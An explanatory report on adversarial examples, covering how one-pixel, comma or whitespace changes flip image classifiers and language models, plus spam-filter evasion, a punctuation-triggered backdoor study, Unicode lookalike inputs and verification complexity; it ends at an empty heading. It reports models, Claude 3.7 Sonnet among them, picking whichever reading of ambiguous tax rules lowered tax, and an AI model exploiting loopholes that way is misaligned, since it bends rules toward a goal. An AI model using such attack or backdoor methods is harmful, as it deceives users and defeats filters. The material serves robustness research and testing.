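# How Very Small Input Changes, Down to One Pixel or One Comma, Flip the Decisions of AI Systems

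## What it means for a tiny change to flip a decision

A flip is a change in an AI system's answer caused by a change in the input that should have made no difference. Image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories, can flip when a few pixels change colour. Language models, which answer by predicting text, can flip when a prompt gains a comma or a space, or uses a different separator. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong answer. Researchers have produced adversarial examples for spam filters, for networks that recognise handwritten digits and photographs, and for language models. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) deals with small changes that mislead convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition.

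Ordinary accuracy figures do not measure this problem. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot observed in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (2018) that developers usually test a model on inputs that resemble its training data, which leaves out inputs that someone has picked because they are hard for the model.

### Scores, margin and decision boundary

A classifier computes a score for each possible answer and returns the answer with the highest score. *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (2018) gives the usual notation for images, in which the input is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel for a grey picture and three for a colour one. The network's raw scores are called logits. A last step called softmax converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1, so they can be treated as probabilities. Softmax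 preserves the order of the scores, so it never changes which answer has the highest score.

The margin is the score of the current answer minus the score of the highest-scoring alternative. A change to the input flips the decision when it pushes the margin below zero. The inputs at which the margin is exactly zero form the decision boundary. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot describe a classifier as a map of all possible inputs, with a region for each answer. Training only approximates the true borders between regions, and adversarial examples lie where the learned borders differ from the true ones.

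A small case shows the arithmetic. Take a classifier with three input features and two answers, "yes" and "no". It multiplies the features by the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, adds up the products, and then adds a constant, the bias, of −0.6. The result is the score of "yes", and "no" always scores 0, so the margin of "yes" equals its score. The input (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives

2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.2,

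and the answer is "yes". Now raise the second feature from 0.3 to 0.6 and leave the others alone:

2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.1.

The answer is now "no". Softmax would put the probability of "yes" at about 55 per cent before the change and 47.5 per cent after it. This small shift reverses the decision because the system picks whichever answer scores higher, however small the margin.

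The gradient is the list of rates at which a score changes as each feature rises. In this classifier it is the list of weights, (2, −1, 0.5), and a tester can use it to choose which feature to change and in which direction. To reduce a margin of 0.2 to zero by changing one feature, the first must fall by 0.1, the second must rise by 0.2, or the third must fall by 0.4. A slightly larger change to the first or second flips the decision, but the third starts at 0.2, so it cannot fall far enough if features have to stay between 0 and 1.

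In a deep network, the gradient varies between inputs and is accurate only close to the input where it was computed, so a search has to recompute it as it moves. The linear case still models the weakness fairly well. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that linear classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, though many people had thought the flaw was specific to deep networks. A later section covers the competing explanations for why such small changes are enough.

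Computing a gradient directly requires access to the model's internals. Testing with that access is called white-box testing, and testing from the outputs alone is called black-box testing. A black-box tester who receives scores can still work out the gradient, with more effort. In the example above, the tester can raise the second feature by 0.1, see the score fall from 0.2 to 0.1, and conclude that the weight is −1. Four queries, one at the start and one per feature, recover all three weights. A tester who receives only the word "yes" learns much less from each query, because the output stays the same until the decision flips.

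In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) add a gray-box setting between the white-box and black-box ones. A gray-box attacker knows the kind of model but not its trained weights, and builds a substitute from similar data. Biggio and Roli also object to the claim that black-box attackers know nothing, since these attackers know what the system is for and, with an image network, that its input features are pixels.

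### A few pixels, or all of them slightly

Whether a change is small depends on how it is measured, and the common measures can give different answers. L0 distance is the number of pixels or features that differ between two inputs, regardless of the size of each difference. L∞ ("L-infinity") distance is the largest change to any single feature, however many features change. L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. *Foolbox* (2017), a software toolkit for robustness tests, includes both L0 and L∞ among its measures. The table applies all three to a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image in which black is 0 and white is 1.

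| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel shifts by 1/255, one grey level | 784 | 0.11 | 0.004 |

By L0, the first change is the smallest possible and the second is the largest, but by the other two measures the first is larger. A person might notice the white speck and would almost certainly miss the shift in grey. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) says that no distance matches human perception perfectly, and it uses all three because most earlier work had picked one of them.

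The linear classifier can flip under either kind of change. Changing one feature by 0.3 flipped it at an L0 distance of 1. Lowering the first and third features by 0.06 and raising the second by 0.06 also flips it, bringing the score to −0.01 at an L0 distance of 3 and an L∞ distance of only 0.06. A test that covers one kind of change may therefore miss the other, and a claim that a system withstands "small changes" is vague unless it specifies the distance measure and the change budget, which is the maximum change allowed. This report mostly covers changes with a small L0 distance, of which the one-pixel attack is the extreme case.

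*Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020) defines L0 as the number of changed pixels, whereas the formula in *Foolbox* counts changed coordinates. A colour pixel has three coordinates, so changing one pixel can give an L0 of 1 under the first definition and 3 under the second.

### How text reaches a language model

A network computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number from a fixed list. A token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and spaces affect where the cuts fall, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The model then works as a classifier over tokens, scoring every token on the list at each step as a possible continuation. In the simplest mode, greedy completion, the program picks the token with the highest score. Text decisions therefore have margins too. If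 a model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, its answer flips from "A" to "B" when the token for "B" scores higher than the token for "A".

*The difference between tokens and words* (2025) describes the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models. The tokenizer turns "Hello world!" into 9906, 1917, 0. The number 1917 stands for " world" with its leading space, while "World" at the start of a sentence is 10343. Every printable character in the basic ASCII set except the space has its own token, numbered as its ASCII code minus 33, so the exclamation mark is 0 and the comma is 11. Adding a comma after "Hello" changes the sequence to 9906, 11, 1917, 0, which moves everything after the comma one place along. The numbers are only labels, each with its own list of learned values. Nothing in the numbering connects " world" with "World", so any similarity between them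 has to come from training.

Deleting a letter can change the token sequence more than adding a comma. In "Hello, world", GPT-2, an older model, encodes " world" as a single token, 995. It has no token for " worl", so deleting the final "d" produces two unrelated tokens, 476 and 75. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, found that this kind of noise tends to cause more trouble for tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens, because one wrong character breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces.

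Adding a space to the end of a prompt can change a language model's output. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 the opening "In the kingdom of the blind, the". Greedy completion produced the rest of the proverb, " one-eyed man is king." When they typed one space after the final "the", the tokenizer added token 220, a lone space, and the continuation became "ills of the world are seen". The probability of "one" as the next word fell from 0.98 to 0.0000005.

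GPT-2's usual token for "one", 530, includes the space before the word. If the prompt already ends with that space, the proverb needs a different token, 505, which is "one" without a space. Vieira and colleagues trace the failure to how people query the model. The program feeds in one particular token sequence, when it should consider every token sequence whose text begins with the characters typed. With their method, the model again treats the space as part of the text to come, and the proverb is again the most likely continuation.

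Language models have some knowledge of the letters inside their tokens, but earlier studies found it incomplete, according to *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026). The way a word is split into tokens can still change a model's answer. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives an example from textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The model answered wrongly when the text contained "bury" but correctly when that word was replaced with "hide".

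The counterpart of L0 for text is edit distance (or Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The trailing space in the proverb is an edit distance of 1. Replacing "bury" with "hide" is a distance of 4, since the two words share no letters. Text has no equivalent of the faint shift in grey, because the smallest possible edit is one whole character. Edit distance also does not measure differences in meaning ("now" and "not" are one substitution apart), so a small value does not show that the answer should have stayed the same.

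How a text is split into tokens depends on the tokenizer, and suppliers replace tokenizers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's notice that Claude Opus 4.7 has a new tokenizer, which can split the same text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens. A prompt format that caused no flips on one version therefore needs to be retested on the next.

### From spam filters to image networks

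Spammers were the first to routinely flip classifiers' decisions. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers added harmless words to their messages and broke up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. In response, some filters removed embedded punctuation before scanning and counted it as further evidence of spam, according to *"In vivo" spam filtering*.

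Dalvi and colleagues analysed a naive Bayes spam filter, which works much like the linear example. Each feature of a message, such as the presence of a word, contributes a number that reflects how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the numbers and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The excess is the margin, which the paper calls the gap. Each alteration lowers the total by some amount but also makes the message less useful to the spammer, who still wants a readable advertisement. The best plan is the set of alterations that covers the gap with the least harm to the advertisement. Finding that set exactly is as hard as the knapsack problem, a famously difficult packing puzzle, but rounding the contributions to a coarse scale makes the calculation manageable.

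This analysis assumes a spammer who knows the filter's numbers. John Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes trials he ran without them and presented at MIT in 2004. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and 0.04 per cent of the altered messages got through. In the second, he put a remote image in each message that reported back on delivery, and he trained another filter on the results. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message past the original filter. He considered the method impractical because blocking remote images cuts off the feedback.

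The study of such changes in image networks began with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They chose a wrong label for an image and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give that label, while keeping all pixel values in their legal range. Finding the exact smallest change is too hard for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum, c|r| + loss(x + r, l), where x is the image, r the change, l the wrong label, and the loss a number that shrinks as the network comes closer to giving the label l. They adjusted the weight c until the label flipped.

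The search succeeded on every network and sample tested, and people could hardly tell the altered pictures from the originals. In one set of photographs, AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

One experiment with handwritten digits compared changes chosen to fool a classifier with random noise. The chosen changes averaged about 0.06 of the range from black to white and reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise some sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable to people, but the classifier still got 51 per cent of them right. Depending on the models, between 2 and 87 per cent of the digits altered to fool one model also fooled another. In black-box testing, an input found on a substitute model may therefore work on the real one.

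Biggio and Roli complain that many later papers date the field from this discovery and overlook the previous decade of work on spam filters and other security systems. Szegedy and colleagues added the finding that networks with excellent test accuracy also had the weakness, even to changes too small to see.

### Searched, accidental and planted

People deliberately searched for all of these flips, but ordinary variation also causes them. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot give the example of a network that may do badly on pictures from a different camera than the one used for its training images. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a study of automatic marking of short answers, reports that adding up to two spaces before or after a prompt led a language model to write very different documents, even though the settings were unchanged.

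A searched flip differs from an accidental one in how the change came about, even if the altered character is the same. The two need different measurements, because a search estimates the worst that can happen within set limits, while a trial with typical variations estimates how often users will run into trouble. A model that handles random typos correctly may still fail on a deliberately chosen one, and a search that succeeds every time does not imply that many users will encounter the failure.

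A trigger planted during training is a different case. In *Punctuation Matters! Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Language Models*, Sheng, Li and colleagues (2023) altered a tenth of the training texts so that a combination of punctuation marks such as "!?" appeared with a label they had chosen. The trained models then gave that label to at least 94 per cent of the test texts that contained the combination.

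## Deciding which changes should leave the answer alone

A changed answer is a fault only if the right answer stayed the same. Altering one pixel seldom changes what a picture shows, so it is usually safe to assume that the right answer is the same. Punctuation changes need more care because punctuation often carries meaning.

Removing the comma from "Let's eat, Grandma" turns an invitation to Grandma into a suggestion to eat her. Shejole, Deoghare and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Assessing and Improving Punctuation Robustness in English-Marathi Machine Translation*, distinguish punctuation that groups words from punctuation that adds emphasis or tone, and consider grouping errors more serious.

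Commas around a relative clause also change what a sentence claims. "Passengers who missed the ferry received a refund" has a restrictive clause, which limits the claim to some of the passengers. With commas, the clause becomes non-restrictive, and "Passengers, who missed the ferry, received a refund" means that all of them missed the ferry and got their money back. The edit distance between the two sentences is only 2, but a system asked whether every passenger received a refund should answer them differently.

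### A missing comma in Maine

In *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017), the First Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered a claim for overtime pay that depended on a missing comma. Maine's overtime law excludes people who do certain kinds of work with certain foods. Its list of exempt activities begins with canning and processing and ends with "storing, packing for shipment or distribution". Oakhurst's drivers delivered perishable food but said that they did not pack it. The dairy read "packing for shipment" and "distribution" as two separate exempt activities, and argued that the drivers therefore had no right to overtime. The drivers read the phrase as one activity, packing, whether for shipment or for distribution. A comma after "shipment" would have settled the dispute in the dairy's favour.

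The dairy argued that "shipment" and "distribution" are synonyms, so the drivers' reading made one of them redundant. It also pointed out that a list normally has a conjunction before its last item, and the only conjunction in this list, "or", comes before "distribution". The rule in Maine's drafting manual is to omit the comma before the last item of a series.

The drivers replied that "shipment" means handing goods to an outside carrier, while "distribution" means the seller's own deliveries. Every undisputed activity in the list ends in "-ing", but "distribution" does not, which suggests that it, like "shipment", is a purpose of packing. The same drafting manual warns that care is needed when an item in the series has a modifier.

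The court still found the exemption ambiguous after considering the law's purpose and history. Maine precedent requires courts to read unclear wage laws liberally to protect workers, so the court adopted the drivers' reading. It reversed the lower court's judgment for the dairy and sent the case back. In February 2018 the dairy agreed to pay $5 million to 127 drivers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oakhurst Dairy’s $5M Settlement Driven by Grammar Rules* (2018). The drivers had sought more than $10 million, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The dairy admitted no wrongdoing, and the Portland Press Herald reported that the deal still needed a judge's approval.

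The exemption was ambiguous without the comma, which would have made its meaning clear. A magistrate judge and a district judge both read it against the drivers, who later won under a rule about unclear wage laws. If a system gives different answers to the two versions of the exemption, a tester cannot call that a fault, because careful readers disagree about what the version without the comma means.

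A language model may also resolve an ambiguity for reasons unrelated to grammar. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested models on tax rules that joined three conditions with "and" and "or" but no commas. For example, a rule might charge 30 per cent to anyone who lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity, and 10 per cent to everyone else. An unmarried donor in New York pays 30 per cent if the first two conditions belong together, and 10 per cent if the last two do. The researchers told the models to keep the tax low, and then swapped the rates. Some models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to switch to whichever reading gave the lower tax. So when a test item is ambiguous, a changed answer may reflect a goal elsewhere in the prompt.

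### Two opposite errors

A system can react to a change that it should ignore, or ignore a change that it should react to. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define both errors in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Here, f(x) is the model's answer to an input x, and O(x) is the right answer, which in practice means the answer that people give. Someone takes an input x that the model answers correctly and changes it into x*, within a set limit on the size of the change.

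- In a sensitivity error, f(x*) differs from f(x) although O(x*) equals O(x). This is a flip.
- In an invariance error, f(x*) equals f(x) although O(x*) differs from O(x). People must still be able to give x* an answer, so an unreadable smudge does not count.

Most tests check only for sensitivity errors and assume that no change within the budget alters the right answer. Whether that assumption holds depends on the distance measure. Every input has some smallest change that alters the right answer. If the budget is smaller than that change, harmless changes just outside the budget may still flip the model's answer. If the budget is larger, a model that gives the same answer throughout the budget must be wrong somewhere inside it.

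To avoid this problem, a tester would need a distance measure that places each input closer to every input with the same right answer than to any input with a different one. Edit distance fails because it does not measure meaning. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the task, since anyone who had one could classify a new input by copying the label of the nearest labelled example.

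### Digits that change while the model's answer stays

Tramèr and colleagues tested the conflict on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, a program searched the training images for the closest picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then grouped the differing pixels into clusters and copied some of the clusters into the test image. Changing only 20 pixels turned one "3" into a "5".

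Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them untouched. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70 per cent of the labellers agreed on a new digit. All labellers agreed on 98 of 100 untouched digits, so the task was easy. Of the 100 few-pixel edits, 55 changed the label, and those 55 altered an average of 25.9 pixels, about 3 per cent of the image.

When an edit changed people's answers, an ordinary network matched the new answer 80 per cent of the time. A network designed to withstand changes to a few pixels matched it only 38 per cent of the time, although both networks scored 99 per cent on unedited digits. The second network was steadier partly because it had become insensitive to strokes that distinguish one digit from another.

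A second experiment used a model with a certificate, a proof that no change within the budget can flip a given answer. The proof guaranteed at least 87 per cent accuracy on the test set when each pixel could shift by up to 0.4 of the range from black to white. On 100 digits that the program had altered within that limit, the model's answers matched the old labels 96 per cent of the time but people's new labels only 63 per cent of the time. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, and on those the model's answers matched people's labels 12 per cent of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, and for many of these images the old answer was no longer right.

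The results concern simple digits, which the researchers chose because no other image task had models that could withstand large changes. They matter little for a budget of one pixel, since the edits that changed people's answers altered about 25 pixels. However, a cautious budget does not fully prevent excessive steadiness. Models trained to withstand changes of 0.2 did worse than an ordinary network on label-changing edits of 0.3 and above, which exceed the budget used in training. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training brought the models closer to people's labels, but those trained for large budgets still did worse than the ordinary network.

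### Tests on language models

Both errors occur in language models. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) tested three small open models for sensitivity errors by changing the names in 677 maths problems or rewriting the numbers in another format. These edits kept the meaning the same, but the models changed their answers on 28.8 to 45.1 per cent of the problems.

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested for both errors with 50 programming exercises from LeetCode, a practice site. One kind of edit changed a decisive word, such as "max" to "min", so that the exercise required a different program. Another deleted the description a tenth at a time. They ran the models' programs against the tests for the original exercise, so a pass meant that the model had solved the original exercise, not the edited one.

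After the word swaps, 54 per cent of the programs had changed enough to fail the old tests. After heavy deletion, only 15 per cent failed. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, seem to have recognised familiar exercises from the name of the function they had to write. When a neutral word replaced that name, the share that failed after a word swap rose to 66 per cent.

These figures are rough. The 54 per cent includes programs that failed the old tests because they were broken, not because they followed the new wording. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the word swaps, and some later swaps undid earlier ones. Ismailov and Asanova put the heaviest deletion at 90 per cent of the prompt, but they also describe removing a tenth of the remaining text at each of ten steps, which would leave about 35 per cent of the prompt.

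Those edits changed words, while two other studies used sentences that lack a helpful punctuation mark. Shejole and colleagues collected 54 of them, such as "What we see, we believe what we hear, we register", which needs a semicolon after "believe". They scored translations into Marathi with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale up to 100. IndicTrans2, a specialised translation system, scored 21.72 on the sentences as written and 26.20 with the punctuation restored. GPT-5-mini scored 18.69 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 23.41 on the sentences as written. The comparison doesn't include scores for those two models with the punctuation restored, so it doesn't show how much of their difficulty came from the missing marks.

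In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) tested people and language models on sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." A comma after "hunted" would prevent the misreading in which the man hunts the deer. They asked "Did the man hunt the deer?" about these sentences and about reordered versions, and counted "no" as correct. People were right 37 per cent of the time on such questions, and o1-preview, the best model tested, averaged 78 per cent. People had a harder task because they saw the sentence one word at a time, with each word shown for less than half a second, while the models received the whole sentence at once.

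Both studies use text with missing punctuation but an unchanged intended meaning, so they measure how well a system recovers from the omission. Neither adds or moves a mark to change the right answer and then checks whether the system's answer changes to match. *Trick or Neat* (2025) comes closer. Some of its small edits to ambiguous sentences change the right label and others don't, and it reports that language models struggle to interpret the sentences. Testers who need to know whether a particular system responds correctly to commas may have to write their own test pairs.

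### Writing and labelling the test pairs

A test should start with a written rule for allowed changes, fixed before anyone sees a result. *Brittlebench* (2026) allows a change if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to answer it. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) uses changes that preserve truth conditions, meaning the new sentence is true in exactly the same situations as the old one. Shortening "The soup was cold and awful" to "The soup was awful" satisfies the *Brittlebench* rule in a sentiment test, because the review is still negative, but it changes the truth conditions.

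An edit that preserves a sentence's truth conditions can still change the correct answer. If the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, changing "The dog barked" to "The dog, barked" keeps the meaning but makes the correct label "ungrammatical". A later section covers a dispute over the grammar labels in a 2023 study of single punctuation marks, which stems from the same problem. The rule should therefore name the task as well as the permitted edits.

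Next, people label the changed inputs without seeing the originals. A labeller who sees both versions knows which comma changed, and may repeat the old answer or look for a difference. The simplest way to prevent this is to mix originals and changed versions, as in the digit experiment, and show each person only one member of any pair. Labellers should see the whole sentence, have no time limit, and be able to answer "cannot tell". With the deer sentence, for example, the answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?" is strictly "not necessarily", as Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge, but their format allowed only yes or no.

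Labelling every changed item takes a lot of work, so *Brittlebench* had three experts label a sample from the kinds of change most likely to affect meaning, such as typos and deleted function words. They labelled 35 items for every combination of benchmark and kind of change. Sampling estimates how often a kind of change alters the meaning, but it leaves individual items with altered meanings in the test.

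Language models are cheaper than human labellers, but using them to validate test items makes the test easier, as the title of *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) states. The paper compares validation by three language models with individual human judgments on pairs of sentences in which only one is meant to be grammatical. The validators are the same sort of system as the models being tested, so they are liable to discard the items that such systems misjudge.

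The tester then drops the items on which people disagree, using a threshold chosen in advance, such as the 70 per cent used in the digit experiment. If people agree on "cannot tell", that counts as a label and the item stays. Dropping items removes difficult language that users will still write, so the results should state how many items were dropped.

The last step is to add pairs in which the answer should change. The table shows four pairs under a rule that allows only adding or removing up to two commas. The votes are invented, with ten labellers for each changed sentence.

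| Original | Changed | Question and original answer | Votes on the changed sentence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In March the clinic moved. | In March, the clinic moved. | When did the clinic move? March | March 10 | Keep: answer should stay |
| Anna said Tom was late. | Anna, said Tom, was late. | Who was late? Tom | Anna 9, Tom 1 | Keep: answer should change |
| Passengers who missed the ferry received a refund. | Passengers, who missed the ferry, received a refund. | Did every passenger receive a refund? Cannot tell | Yes 8, cannot tell 2 | Keep: answer should change |
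| The fee covers drying, packing for storage, or delivery. | The fee covers drying, packing for storage or delivery. | Does the fee cover delivery? Yes | Yes 5, no 3, cannot tell 2 | Drop: no agreement |

A system that deletes every comma before reading gives the same answer to both members of every pair, so a test that only counts changed answers would find no fault in it. According to the labels, it is right to keep its answer on the clinic pair but wrong to keep it on the Anna and ferry pairs. A system that changes its answer whenever a comma changes would fail the clinic pair, and it would pass the other two only if its new answers were "Anna" and "yes". The tester should report separate rates for pairs where the answer should stay the same and pairs where it should change, because a large set of the first kind would otherwise hide the failures of a system that ignores punctuation.

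## Counting the possible changes

Given a written rule for the allowed changes, the simplest test is to try them all. If none flips the answer, the system passes for that input. This works only while the number of changes is small, and each extra pixel or punctuation mark the rule covers multiplies that number. The times below assume a system that answers 1,000 queries a second.

### Pixels

C(v,t) is the number of ways to choose t pixels out of v. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 pixels, so there are 784 choices for the first pixel of a pair and 783 for the second. The order doesn't matter, so we divide by 2 to get C(784,2) = 306,936. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts for four, five and six pixels, and each extra pixel multiplies the count by more than 100.

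These are only the places where a change can happen. In a greyscale image, each chosen pixel can also take any of 255 other grey levels, and the last column of the table includes these choices.

| Pixels changed | Sets of pixels | Time at one query per set | Images, counting all grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 0.8 seconds | 199,920 |
| 2 | 306,936 | 5 minutes | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 181 days | 6.6 × 10¹⁹ |
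| 5 | 2.4 × 10¹² | 77 years | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 10,000 years | 8.7 × 10²⁸ |

Changing one pixel at a time and trying every grey level takes a little over three minutes. The same test for every pair of pixels takes 231 days. A tester could save time by trying only black and white at each pixel, but would miss any flip that occurs only at a grey in between.

A pixel in an ordinary colour image can take 2²⁴ values, about 16.8 million. A 32-by-32 image has 1,024 pixels, so changing one pixel can produce about 1,024 × 2²⁴ images, or 1.7 × 10¹⁰. Testing them all for a single picture would take 199 days at 1,000 images per second.

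Some verification tools can check every value of a chosen set of pixels in one step, so the last column of the table no longer matters. Shapira and colleagues still consider it infeasible to check sets of more than two pixels one at a time. A later section explains covering designs, which reduce the number of sets to check.

### Punctuation and letters

Suppose the rule allows a tester to insert m punctuation marks, of k different kinds, into a text of n tokens. The new text has n + m places. The tester chooses m of them for the marks, and the original tokens fill the rest in their old order. Each mark can be any of the k kinds, so the number of texts is

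C(n + m, m) × kᵐ.

The formula counts some texts twice if the original already contains marks of the same kinds, since a comma inserted before an existing comma gives the same text as one inserted after it. For a text of 20 tokens and 30 kinds of mark, it gives these figures:

| Marks inserted | Possible texts | Time at 1,000 queries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 630 | 0.6 seconds |
| 2 | 207,900 | 3.5 minutes |
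| 3 | 48 million | 13 hours |
| 4 | 8.6 billion | 100 days |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10¹² | 41 years |

A tester can therefore check one mark exhaustively, and two if the test set is small, but not five. Even with faster hardware that ran a million queries a second, checking five marks would take 15 days, and checking six would take more than five years.

Published counts can differ from these because authors count different things. *Punctuation-level Attack* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2023) allows n positions where the formula above allows n + 1, and counts each insertion order separately, so every two-mark text is counted twice. For the same text, this gives 600 possibilities for one mark and 378,000 for two.

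Wang and colleagues also count other edits to a single mark. If the text has t marks, there are t deletions, about kt replacements and about nt moves. With two marks in the 20-token text, that adds roughly 100 edits to the 630 insertions, and testing them all still takes less than a second.

Letters offer more choices because a text has more characters than tokens. Inserting, deleting or replacing one character in a 100-character sentence, using the 95 printable ASCII characters, can produce about 19,000 different texts. Two such edits can produce roughly 180 million, which would take about 50 hours to test at 1,000 per second. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) reports that an earlier verification method runs the model once for each possible single-character replacement, which can mean tens of thousands of runs for a long text.

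The count grows much faster if the limit on changes applies to each word instead of the whole text. *Robust Encodings* (2020) allows one typo in every word, as long as the first and last letters stay in place. The choices for each word multiply, so the four words "the movie was miserable" have 431,842,320 variants, which would take five days to query. The choices also multiply when words can be replaced with similar words. Film reviews in a standard collection then have a median of 10³¹ variants, according to *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), and one review has 10²⁷¹.

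### Why the real number is larger

These figures are for one input, and each input has its own set of changes. Testing every three-mark insertion would take about 13 hours for one 20-token sentence and about a year and a half for 1,000 of them, and the results would not cover any other sentence. Longer inputs also have larger sets. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) treats exhaustive checking as a valid option for text because the set is finite, but finds that some sentences have extremely large sets even when most are manageable.

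Users also make several kinds of change at once. If each of 20 words has five synonyms, there are 100 ways to replace one word. Combined with the 630 ways to insert one mark, that makes 63,000 texts with both changes. A tester who checks each kind of change separately tries only 730 texts, none with both changes. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) tests such combinations, for example up to two deleted function words, two duplicated words and two synonyms in the same sentence.

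Thirty is also a low estimate of the kinds of mark that can appear in a text. Unicode, the standard list of characters for the world's writing systems, has more than 150,000. Some look the same as others in most fonts, such as the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а", and some are invisible, such as the zero-width space. If 40 letters of a sentence each have one lookalike, the sentence has 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 × 10¹²) versions that a reader could not tell apart. Testing them all at 1,000 per second would take about 35 years. Each version is a different input to a language model, because the tokenizer works from character codes and not from the shapes on the screen.

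### Deciding whether a flip exists

A problem with many possible changes can still be easy to solve. A linear classifier with 784 yes-or-no features has 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five features, but a tester does not need to check them all. Each feature changes the score by a fixed amount, whatever the others do, so the tester sorts the features by how much they reduce the margin and changes the top five. If that does not flip the answer, no other five will. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, show that there is a fast way to determine whether a given number of changes can flip the answer of a linear model or a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. The time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

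For neural networks, the same question is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly. Here, a tester can check whether a proposed change flips the decision by running the network on the changed input. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all the others. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers believe none exists.

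*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives a proof for networks built from ReLUs, units that output 0 for negative numbers and pass positive ones through unchanged. The proof turns 3-SAT, a puzzle known to be NP-complete, into a network. The puzzle has yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses, such as "a, or not b, or c", and the task is to find values that make every clause true.

With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a single ReLU can check that clause:

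y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + (1 − b) + c)).

If a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, the inner sum is 0 and y = 0, so the clause is false. If a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, the inner sum is 2, the ReLU outputs 0, and y = 1. The ReLU keeps y from rising above 1 when more than one part of the clause is true.

A final unit adds up the y values, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true. Suppose the network answers "yes" at that total and "no" otherwise. If an input gets "no" and the budget allows every variable to change, a flip exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could always decide quickly whether a flip exists could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

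Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, point out two gaps in the original proof. It assumed without argument that some solution is short enough to write down quickly, and its treatment of inputs between 0 and 1 did not fully work. They repaired both, so the result stands. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in NP, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

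Katz and colleagues stated their result for questions about a network's inputs and outputs in general. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023), Marro and Lombardi proved it for the question of whether a flip exists within a given distance, including L∞ distance. Barceló and colleagues proved the L0 version, in which at most k yes-or-no features change.

The difficulty comes from the ReLUs as well as from the number of inputs. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that verification is NP-hard even for a network with one input and one output. Each ReLU is either active, passing its number on, or inactive, giving 0. Once these states are fixed, the network behaves like a linear model and verification is easy, but n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Sälzer and Lange show that verification can be done quickly if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

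### Counting the flips

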